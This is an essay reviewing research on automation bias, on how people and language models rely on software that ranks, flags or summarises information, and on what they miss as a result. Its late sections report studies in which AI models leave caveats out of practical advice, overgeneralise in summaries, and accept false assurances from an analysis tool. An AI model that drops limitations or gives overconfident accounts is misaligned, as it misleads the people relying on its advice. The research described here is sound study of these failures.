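The participants' opinions of PAL were much more favourable than its measured results. In a final survey comparing the systems directly, 85% of their answers favoured PAL. Most of the survey's statements claimed that PAL was better, which may have encouraged participants to agree, so Fischer treated the survey separately.

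PAL was also hard to learn, and after weeks of training a few participants were still only marginally competent. A minister wouldn't spend weeks learning a program, though her private office might. Even after training, users could lose track of new information on a cluttered screen, because the Command Post of the Future had no inbox.

The exercise was also easier in some ways than working in a real headquarters, because the teams had far less intelligence to search and sat close enough to talk to each other. Fischer expected PAL to be more valuable with a larger and messier database, which is plausible but untested. Because PAL automated many kinds of work, we can't tell from the results how much of any benefit came from drawing attention to important items.

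### Holding back messages from busy people

In the early 2000s, DARPA's augmented cognition programme tried to measure how busy a person was and adapt the computer accordingly. Dylan Schmorrow, who managed it, told Avionics (2005) that the researchers had matched different mental bottlenecks with different military uses. In the Army's project, which concerned attention, the computer would avoid interrupting a soldier with medium- or low-priority messages during a demanding task but would still deliver high-priority ones.

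Honeywell, an American technology company, built the software for this, the Communications Scheduler. Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2005), in *The Communications Scheduler*, explain the need for it with an incident from a well-known raid. A commander was concentrating so hard that he missed radio messages telling him the plan had changed, until another commander grabbed him. When he then radioed his own troops, they didn't respond either.

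The scheduler used sensors on the head and body to estimate the soldier's workload from brain activity and heartbeat. It combined this estimate with the soldier's current task and each message's priority. Messages that were both urgent and critical to the mission had the highest priority. The scheduler could deliver a message immediately, delay it, repeat an important one more insistently, present it as text instead of sound, or delete it once it was out of date.

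Honeywell first tested the scheduler in a modified computer game, where players moved through city streets among friendly and enemy forces. Dorneich and colleagues reported that the scheduler at least doubled message comprehension and situational awareness. Honeywell's researchers were evaluating their own product, and the gain might be smaller in the field.

Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012) later tested a version of the scheduler outdoors, as described in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*. When a soldier's workload became very high, the scheduler sent low-priority radio messages to a handheld computer as text to read later. It still delivered high-priority messages by radio, announced by a louder tone. Overloaded users did better at their main task when the scheduler managed interruptions, but their situational awareness on secondary tasks got worse.

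Both sets of results can be right. Someone with fewer interruptions may understand the messages that reach them much better and still know less about everything else. A minister dealing with a flood would probably handle it better if her office held back other business for two hours, but a message about a dam would also reach her two hours late unless somebody had given it a high priority.

Some of the messages held back may also have been important, even if they were a low priority for the commander's current task. Dorneich and colleagues point out that many radio messages concern other units, but that a commander still has to follow them to avoid firing on those units.

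This result is less favourable than the Swedish test, in which an adaptive filter improved busy radar operators' awareness. People chose by hand what that filter hid, which may partly explain the difference. The tasks also differed, since a radar operator watches one screen while a soldier has to track several things at once, which is closer to a senior official's day.

An adaptive system can also misjudge when someone is busy. Honeywell's sensors correctly distinguished high from low workload 70 to 95% of the time when people were moving around. Dorneich and colleagues compared the scheduler to a good administrative assistant. Most ministers already have several such assistants, and a private secretary can see when the minister is on the telephone.

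### What executives said about their own systems

Long before AI dashboards, many large companies gave their top managers executive information systems. These displayed summary figures, often used colour to mark those that were off target, and let managers open the underlying details. In the early 1990s, the business researchers Dorothy Leidner and Joyce Elam surveyed executives who used these systems. Those who had used them longer and more often reported identifying problems and making decisions faster, and analysing decisions more thoroughly.

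These studies are valuable because their subjects were executives making real decisions. An executive's day has much in common with a minister's, and a figure that turns red when it misses a target is a simple form of highlighting. But the results are based on the executives' own accounts. Nobody checked whether they had found problems they would otherwise have missed, or whether their faster decisions were good.

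The link between heavy use and better decisions has other explanations. An executive who likes the system will use it more and probably rate it more highly. One who already works quickly and analyses carefully may be more drawn to it. A manager whose company has bought an expensive system may also have good reason to say that it makes her more thorough.

Such reports can mislead, because people can misjudge both how much a tool helps and how well they manage without it. Fischer's participants strongly preferred PAL, but their measured performance improved only a little. The students in the first CHEX experiment overestimated how many changes they would notice by themselves. The surveys are therefore better evidence that executives found the systems useful than that the systems helped them find more of what mattered.

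### The US Air Force's 2025 experiments

The best-known recent tests are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, a series of wargames held in 2025. They examined whether AI could help battle managers, the officers who match aircraft and weapons to targets. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) compiles figures that Air Force officials gave in press releases and interviews.

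In one experiment, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour and ranked them based on the situation and the commander's intent. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the project, said early results showed that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and offered 30 times as many solutions.

Another test compared American, Canadian and British personnel with AI tools built by industry. The personnel took an average of 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The tools were 90% faster, and 97% of their recommendations met the same standard. If "90% faster" means 90% less time, the tools took about two minutes.

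| | Military personnel | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | 19 minutes on average | 90% faster |
| Viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% |

These are large differences, but Collins doesn't say how many people took part, how the judges assessed the plans, or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. Those details matter because the human score is surprisingly low. If trained personnel produced unworkable plans more than half the time, the problems may have been unusually hard, the standard unusually strict, or the setting unfamiliar. Ohlund also said that nobody had observed AI "hallucinations", meaning made-up or incorrect outputs. That is encouraging, although 3% of the AI's recommendations in the test against people still fell short.

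Capt. Steven Mohan, who oversees standards at an air control squadron, said this work takes people a long time because a battle manager may need one weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. Software removes much of this mental effort by using the available data to rank the workable combinations. In most cases the AI also gave reasons for its ranking, which an officer could check.

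However, the volume of output creates its own difficulty. The first experiment's 6,000 solutions amount to about 300 per problem. A commander with 300 options would be worse off if the list had no order. But she would look at the first few, so the ranking would largely decide which plans she considered.

DASH also tested a different task from the one that worries critics of dashboards. The machines recommended what to do about problems that the organisers gave them. The organisers gave the human participants their problems too, so nobody had to notice one. Similar software might help the minister's staff draw up evacuation plans for the villages below the dam, perhaps in minutes instead of hours, but somebody would first have to read the engineer's message and realise that the villages were in danger.

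## What happens to the items the machine leaves out

In most of the experiments where software helped people find things, it had picked out the right things. To learn what happens when it misses something important, researchers have to plant important events that the software doesn't mention and compare how many of those events people notice with and without the software.

### Events the aid didn't mention

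Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test of this kind, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, in 1999. Eighty students each operated a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. Their main task, which needed constant attention, was to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. They faced 100 of these events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each.

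Half the students had a monitoring aid, which announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but said the gauges and the map were always right. The aid displayed nothing for six events, and six times it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. *Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA, gives the average results.

| | With the aid | Without it |
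|---|---|---|
| Unflagged events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Total score, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported to pilots that students with the aid missed 41% of the unflagged events, while students without it missed 3%. These were omission errors in the strict sense, because the gauge in front of the students was in the red. The aided students also made commission errors, following about 65% of the wrong instructions.

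Both groups faced the same six events, so the difficulty of the events the aid missed can't explain the gap. This comparison is therefore better evidence than most reports from real offices, where a person might also have missed the items the software missed.

Supporters of machine prioritisation can cite the same experiment, since the aided students scored higher overall. If anything, the totals favour the unaided students, because the figures add up only if those students received full marks for the six events with wrong instructions, which they never saw. The 3% also makes their performance look better than it was, because any response counted as noticing an unflagged event, even the wrong button. On the 88 ordinary events, they responded correctly only about 82% of the time.

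The aided students missed events even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. A minister who honestly says she doesn't fully trust her dashboard may still rely on it more than she realises.

The students with the aid also made no visible use of the attention it saved them. They followed the moving target no better than the students without it, and they found the experiment just as difficult. This is evidence against the hope that software that watches for routine events will free people to do something else well, although following a target with a joystick is a poor test of how a general might use the time saved.

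The task was also easy to check by hand. The students had four gauges on the same screen as everything else and could see at a glance whether one was in the red. To make a similar check, the minister would have to open the fifty-seventh item on her list and work out what seepage means for an old earth dam. She would probably do that less often than the students looked at their gauges, even though her work matters far more to her than the simulator did to them.

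### A marked target beside an unmarked one

Marking one important thing can also make people miss another one close to it. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested this for the US Army, which was considering helmet displays that would superimpose information on a soldier's view. Sixteen participants, half of them Army personnel, searched images of hilly terrain on the walls around them for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines, while watching a bar on the display and pressing a button whenever it grew too long.

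The display marked every tank and half of the mines, but no soldiers. An arrow pointed towards the target, then turned into a frame once the target came into view.

Occasionally the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which the display never marked. The device was always close to a tank or a soldier, and the researchers made it more visible against the background than the other targets. Participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else.

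Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a marked tank.

The marks did save time on the targets that participants expected. Participants found marked mines much faster than unmarked ones, although they found about as many of each. But the marks also seem to have made them miss some of the targets that mattered most.

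Two features of the design may exaggerate that effect. The marked neighbour was always a tank and the unmarked one always a soldier, and tanks may be easier to spot. Each search also ended when the participant reported one target, so anyone who reported the tank first had no chance to find the device afterwards. A minister can keep reading after she finds one urgent item, but she has only forty minutes, and a border incident in red at the top of the screen could easily use up most of them.

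The device's rarity caused some of the misses, regardless of the software. Participants missed the device more than a quarter of the time even when it was beside an unmarked soldier, although they knew it was the top priority. People look less hard for things they seldom see, and this would also apply to a duty officer with a pile of paper.

*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, explains that when software can identify only some of the targets, its users have to do two searches, one for the targets it marks and one for everything else. The marks help only with the first search, but they appear on the screen used for both.

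A later experiment suggests that people neglect the unmarked targets less if they have reason to doubt the marks. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, 16 military personnel did a similar search with marks that were right either every time or 75% of the time. They found more of the unexpected targets near a marked object when the marks were less reliable. Yeh's doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports the same result, but apparently from the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation.

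### Why people stop looking

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave the standard explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of decades of experiments. They argued that people who miss a machine's errors have usually shifted their attention to other work competing for it.

Suppose a private secretary has to answer the telephone, arrange the minister's day and check what the dashboard has ranked low. Nobody else will do the first two jobs, while the software already seems to be doing most of the third, so he sensibly spends his time on the first two. Most days nothing goes wrong, so he sees no reason to check more, and he checks a little less each month. By the time the software leaves out a report about a dam, he may have stopped checking altogether.

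Parasuraman and Manzey thought people could also fail to attend to evidence they were looking straight at. A person may read a figure that contradicts the machine without taking in what it means. The secretary might see the dam report while scrolling and remember only that it was near the bottom.

Their account fits an experiment that Parasuraman published with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while software monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. For some participants the software was equally reliable throughout, and for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. People with the steady software caught far fewer of the faults it missed. When monitoring the engine was their only task, participants caught these faults very efficiently,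 however reliable the software was.

Skitka preferred explanations that don't depend on competing tasks. In an interview with Aviation Today, she said people like to take shortcuts, and asked why anyone would bother to monitor a computer that always seems to get it right. She and her colleagues also compared an automated aid to a teammate. People who share a job put in less effort and feel less responsible for the result. People may also defer to a computer because they believe it is cleverer than they are.

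The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If competing work is the cause, an official could protect herself by setting aside a quiet half-hour to go through the low-ranked items. She could spend that half-hour and still not look properly if people simply do less whenever a machine shares the job.

Later evidence suggests that competing work is only part of the answer. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed 40 studies in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017) and found automation bias even in people who had only one task. These tasks usually involved diagnosing a problem rather than watching for a signal, and checking the machine's answer took a lot of mental effort. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on software that warns doctors about mistakes in prescriptions. Participants made far fewer mistakes when the software flagged an error, but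 they missed errors it hadn't flagged, and neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected this.

People may stop checking because they are busy or because checking is hard. Both reasons apply to a minister. She has little time, and judging whether a low-ranked report is unimportant takes almost as much work as reading it properly.

Lyell and Coiera also found that consistently accurate aids lead to more automation-bias errors than aids whose accuracy varies. This agrees with the results of the 1993 engine experiment and with Yeh's results for less reliable marks. It also supports the critics' fear that an office will check less after it buys a better dashboard.

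Users of a dashboard that drops a quarter of the important items have frequent reminders to check what it left out, but they also have far more to find. A worse tool is therefore not necessarily safer, and whether an office gains or loses depends on how these two effects combine.

### Working out when a tool helps

Three quantities are enough for a rough calculation. Let r be the tool's recall, the chance that it flags an important item. Let u be the chance that people find an important item without the tool, and c the chance that people using the tool find an important item it hasn't flagged.

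If users read everything the tool flags, they find a share r of the important items that way. The tool leaves out the remaining share, 1 − r, and users find a fraction c of those by themselves. Their total is therefore:

r + (1 − r)c

The tool helps when this is greater than u. Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest recall that is worth having:

r > (u − c) / (1 − c)

If people searched just as well with the tool as without it, c would equal u and the right-hand side would be zero. Even a poor tool would then help, because it could only add to what people found. In this model, all the harm comes from people searching less. If a dashboard hides unflagged items so that nobody ever sees them, c is zero, and the tool helps only if it finds more than people would have found alone.

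In an invented case, a minister's staff find 70% of important items unaided, so u = 0.7. Once they have a dashboard, they find only 10% of the important items it leaves out, so c = 0.1. The dashboard must then flag more than 0.6 / 0.9, or about 67%, of important items to be worth using.

Suppose that 90% of important items are of a familiar kind, such as a prison disturbance or a border incident, and the tool flags 90% of these. The other 10% are novel, and the tool flags only 30% of them. Out of 100 important items:

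| | Familiar | Novel | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important items | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Found without the tool | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Flagged by the tool | 81 | 3 | 84 |
| Not flagged, but found by its users | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Found with the tool | 81.9 | 3.7 | 85.6 |

In the table, overall detection rises from 70% to about 86%, but detection of novel items falls from 70% to 37%. Supporters and critics could therefore both cite the table accurately. An office that measured only overall detection would report a success and miss the decline for novel items.

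With the tool, the office finds about 19 more familiar items but misses about 3.3 more novel ones. The office is worse off if missing a novel item does more than about 5.7 times as much harm as missing a familiar one. That is quite possible when the familiar item is a late report on a prison disturbance and the novel one concerns a dam above three villages.

The result depends on several of the invented numbers. The example assumes that people find novel items as readily as familiar ones, which may overstate their ability. If the minister's staff would have found only 30% of the novel items unaided, the same tool would raise detection of those items too, to 37%. The critics' case therefore depends on people being good at noticing unfamiliar dangers as well as on software being bad at it.

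How far the search for unflagged items declines also matters. To find 70% of novel items with this tool, users would need to find about 57% of the unflagged ones, instead of 10%. The students in Skitka's experiment found 59% of unflagged events, but they had four gauges in plain view.

Assuming that users read everything flagged makes the tool look better. If the minister runs out of time and reads only 80% of the important items it flags, her total falls to about 69%, slightly below what her staff found without it. A list too long to finish can cancel the entire benefit of a tool with good recall.

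Skitka's results can be put through the same formula. The unaided students noticed 97% of the six critical events and the aided students 59%, so the aid had to announce about 93% of events to be worth having. It announced 94%. As a way of noticing events, then, it was barely worth having, and the higher scores came mostly from telling students which button to press. (This takes for granted that they responded to everything it announced.)

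The software has to meet such a high standard there because people could do the job well by themselves. On the Navy-style map, students in the CHEX experiments correctly identified only 34% of critical changes without help. Software for that task would be worth having if it caught just over a third of the changes, even if its users never noticed any others. This partly explains why experiments on crowded displays tend to favour the machine, while those with a few gauges tend to favour the person.

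Both u and c are hard for the minister to know. Her office can estimate r if someone searches the items the software rejected, but to estimate u it would have to find out what her staff would have noticed if they had never had the dashboard. That is easiest to measure before anyone switches the dashboard on.

### What a machine's summary leaves out

The formula counts each item as either found or missed, but a summary can mention an item and omit what made it important. If the minister's note mentions the dam but not the three-day rise, the formula still counts the dam as found.

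Doctors have made some of the most careful comparisons between machine and human summaries. When a patient leaves hospital, someone condenses the record of the stay for whoever treats the patient next, a task similar to what a private office does for a minister. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, compared summaries by doctors and a model for 100 hospital stays. Doctors who didn't know which was which rated the two about the same for overall quality, but found the model's more concise, more coherent and less comprehensive. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors each and the doctors' 1.82, counting omissions, inaccuracies and inventions.

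The typical error was about equally harmful in both. Even so, the pattern is worrying for an office that reads only the summary, because the summaries that left out more would look slightly better if judged on how they read.

Summaries can also overstate. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 machine summaries with the scientific texts they came from. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the original, such as a statement that a drug helps patients when the original said only that it had helped the patients in one trial. Three of the ten models did this in 26 to 73% of cases, even when asked to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in summaries written by models than in those written by people.

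This kind of overstatement is also an omission, because the model has dropped the words that limited the claim, such as who took part or how long the effect lasted. If the engineer writes that one gauge, read by hand, suggests rising seepage, a summary that says seepage is rising sounds more useful but leaves out his reason for doubt.

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with far more capable ones, but greater capability may not correct this fault. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to generalise more than older ones. Evidence from 2026 also suggests that a model can have information about a limitation and still leave it out because of how the request is worded.

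In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Claude) six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In each scenario, two things rose or fell together, but the evidence was too weak to show that one had caused the other, for example because there was no control group. Each model answered 60 prompts that asked for academic scrutiny of the evidence and 60 that asked for practical advice.

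In the academic setting, 91.7 to 100% of the models' answers included a warning that the evidence couldn't support a causal claim. When the models were asked for practical advice on the same figures, only 6.7 to 18.3% of their answers included it. Only one of 200 answers to prompts for concrete recommendations, or for a justification of them, kept the warning. The models could still identify the problem, since they restored the warning in 71.4 to 100% of cases when Okumura asked them to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships.

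Okumura tested advice rather than summaries, used scenarios on a single subject, and did not compare the models with people. Human consultants also tend to drop caveats when a client wants to know what to do. But a minister's office is more likely to ask what it should do about a report than to request academic scrutiny of it. If this result extends beyond business advice, the office would routinely get the less cautious answer from models that could have given a more cautious one.

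### When one program relies on another

In many dashboards, the language model that writes the summary receives reports with scores, labels or notes already added by an earlier program. Much like Skitka's students, it has an aid that is usually right and evidence it could check for itself.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models behave in this position by asking them to decide whether pieces of computer code contained a security flaw. They gave the models notes from an analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, but others wrongly reported that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing. The models also had the code itself, so they could have checked any of these claims. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 judgements.

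True notes barely affected accuracy. False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models' answers also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances.

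Like Skitka's students, the models were bad at finding a problem when the tool gave them no reason to look. But her students also followed most of the wrong instructions, whereas the models tended to check an alarm before accepting it. A false assurance also goes further than silence, because it implies that someone has already looked.

A ranking program that labels the dam report "routine" would give the minister the equivalent of a false assurance. Liu and Gao's results suggest that a model writing the morning note might accept that label, but would probably recheck the report if it were wrongly labelled "urgent". If the model accepted "routine", the minister's private secretary might be reassured that two programs had processed the report, when only one had really assessed it. This extrapolates from short pieces of C and C++ code to government paperwork, and the paper is a preprint, so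 it is best taken as a reason to test such systems rather than as a prediction.

A very small early trial in the same research shows how even accurate notes can narrow a search. Without notes, one model correctly judged 10 of 30 pairs of code samples, each made up of a flawed version and a repaired one. When Liu and Gao gave it true facts about the code as a checklist, it judged only five or six pairs correctly. It was more likely to declare the code safe once it had dealt with everything on the list.

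Instructing the models to be careful did not reliably help, and the wording that worked best at first failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. It worked better to have the model check each of the analyser's claims separately before judging the code, and then to show it which claims were false. With this method, one model recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy when given false assurances. A second model improved by about half as much, too little to rule out chance.

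## Whether expertise and training protect against over-reliance

The people who missed so many unannounced events in Skitka's flight simulator were students. A minister's private secretary has years of experience, and an army can teach its officers about AI before it gives them a dashboard. If experience or training makes people check more, the student results exaggerate the danger.

Researchers have mostly studied this by giving people advice and seeing whether they change their minds, which is easier than finding out what they failed to notice.

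### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right about half the time.

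Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence, in which people know enough about AI to be impressed by it but too little to see its limits.

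The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including from wrong to right. The top end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Another of their results is more persuasive. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with little AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. So the people with the most background were better at judging when to believe the machine, not simply more suspicious of it.

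Nobody in this survey received training, and people who already know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways. Still, the curve is a reason to be wary of the half-day course a ministry might offer with its new dashboard. A minister who learns what the software can do, but not how it fails, could end up relying on it more.

### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The two studies share authors and data, so they aren't independent.

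The comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice for themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
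| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two rows on wrong advice describe the same behaviour. The AI was right in about half of the easy rounds, so participants had no wrong advice to follow in those rounds. Excluding them roughly doubles both rates, to about 8% and 18%. The published estimates also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' background in AI and attitudes to it. The higher figures are more useful to an official who wants to know how often bad advice misleads people.

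Even those figures are probably too low, because some participants had already made the AI's mistake by themselves, so its advice couldn't mislead them. Among participants who started with the right answer, the share who abandoned it must have been higher than the figures suggest.

The last row may not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The AI gave correct advice in only about half of the rounds, so the rate of discounting it could hardly exceed 50%. A rate of 45% would mean that almost everybody who received correct advice turned it down. It seems more likely that the count includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

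The number of rounds supports this reading. Four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people playing five easy rounds each should produce about 1,560 such rounds, whatever their first answers were. That is close to the 1,592 in the paper's table. The 45% is therefore poor evidence of algorithm aversion in either group.

The difference between the groups in following wrong advice is large and probably real, but military training is only one possible cause. The civilians' practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, so neither seems to explain it fully. However, West Point selects its students, and the researchers had no untrained cadets for comparison. They acknowledge that they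 can't prove the training caused the difference.

The civilian data also date from 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task doesn't change, but by 2025 far more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets were training for one country's army.

It is also hard to tell whether the cadets were discerning or just stubborn, because the experiment included only unreliable advisers. After receiving advice from any source, the cadets changed 14% of their answers, compared with 23% for the civilians. Suppose a cadet identifies 77% of aircraft correctly on her own, as the cadets did in practice. Adopting every suggestion from an adviser who is right half the time would lower her score to 50%, so reluctance to change answers looks like good judgement. If the adviser were right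 90% of the time, adopting every suggestion would raise her score to 90%, and never changing an answer would leave her 13 points lower.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described testing as unfinished. The civilians made almost no distinction. In real life, the cadets' habit is a good one, since a tested system should be more reliable. It didn't help them in the experiment because the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other.

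### Decisions to strike or shoot

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, describes a task closer to approving an attack than choosing between two labels for a picture. The researchers built a replica of an AI system that supports military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

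In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, but the difference disappeared when they received more detail. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

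These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But they compare trust in a machine with trust in people, so they don't show whether soldiers trust both too much. If officers approved 80% of the strikes suggested by analysts and 70% of those suggested by software, they would be favouring the analysts but might still be approving many bad strikes from either source. The lower approval rate for software would be a mistake only if the rejected strikes deserved approval.

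The findings also seem at odds with reports from Gaza. Operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected militants, reportedly often approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, according to a passage from the article quoted by a reader of Schneier's blog. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the way the army used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders had agreed to accept.

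The reports could be at least partly right and the experiments accurate too, because a participant judging a few strikes for researchers has time to be careful, whereas an officer at war may have a long queue and orders to get through it. Kahn and colleagues also point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures, and testing individual officers for bias won't reveal it. A private secretary told to pass on the dashboard's top twenty items is working under such a procedure.

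Dobos and colleagues also found no over-reliance in their Australian experiment with 81 trainee officers. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers with a weapon or with something harmless such as a camera. The trainee controlled a remote gun and had to decide whether to fire. Some clips carried labels in the style of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The trainees' accuracy often depended on what the stranger was holding, but neither right nor wrong labels made a detectable difference to it.

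The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them all. Dobos and colleagues suggest another reason, that people prefer what they can see for themselves to second-hand information. The trainees could look at the stranger's hands, whereas the minister depends on reports.

### Specialists doing their own work

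Cadets and trainees know their profession mainly from the classroom, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts on a task from their own field. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen.

The experts' estimates improved overall with the AI. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11%. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always give the same estimate twice. Still, the AI's suggestion influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

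More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had felt surer of their answers when working alone, but experts who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more. An office therefore needs to know when an official's confidence arose before treating it as a sign of independence. A private secretary who feels sure because the dashboard agrees with him may be less likely to question it than one who was sure of his judgement before the dashboard arrived.

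The international aircraft survey shows a similar pattern for skill. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer after 18% of AI suggestions, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Skill seems to protect people by giving them a judgement of their own to compare with the AI's suggestion.

Researchers do not agree that expertise always protects against over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data. The results conflicted on whether domain experts show automation bias, even among systems with the same degree of automation. They blame much of the confusion on studies that describe their tasks poorly and test too few of the system's intended users.

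They also separate expertise in a subject from expertise in data analysis and in AI. That distinction is useful in a minister's office, where an economist may understand statistics but know nothing about dams. A retired water engineer would see at once why three days of rising seepage matter, even if he had never heard of a language model. He would be the best person to question a low ranking for that report, but would be of little help with a ranking of asylum cases. Nobody in the office is an expert on all six hundred items, so expertise will protect the office unevenly, and probably least against the unfamiliar dangers that software also tends to rank low.

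### What senior officers say they trust

Very few researchers have managed to study people near the top of an organisation. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the armed forces will choose future generals and admirals from this group.

Lushenko asked officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of it, which differed at random in features such as accuracy, purpose, human control and civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate versions and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 when humans kept some control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust fell furthest, to 0.47, for the versions that killed the most civilians.

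These officers did not trust AI blindly. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Their answers varied with the AI's stated accuracy and its consequences.

Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for carrying out strikes, which is reasonable because a bad strike kills people directly. But dashboards handle intelligence, so officers may be least cautious about the kind of software that determines what they see.

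The survey measured what officers said, not how much they would rely on such a system. Lushenko also told them how accurate each system was and how many people had died, which they would seldom know in practice. A minister seldom knows what share of the important items her dashboard catches, so she can't adjust her trust accordingly.

### Time pressure

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure, such as a minister might face when reading her papers, increases reliance on software. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images that experts assessed. Under the limit, the experts reversed correct answers no more often than without it, but they gave the AI's suggestions more weight and made larger errors when those suggestions misled them. The AI also offset some of the harm that time pressure did to their unaided work, so removing it wouldn't have been the obvious remedy.

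Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from haste.

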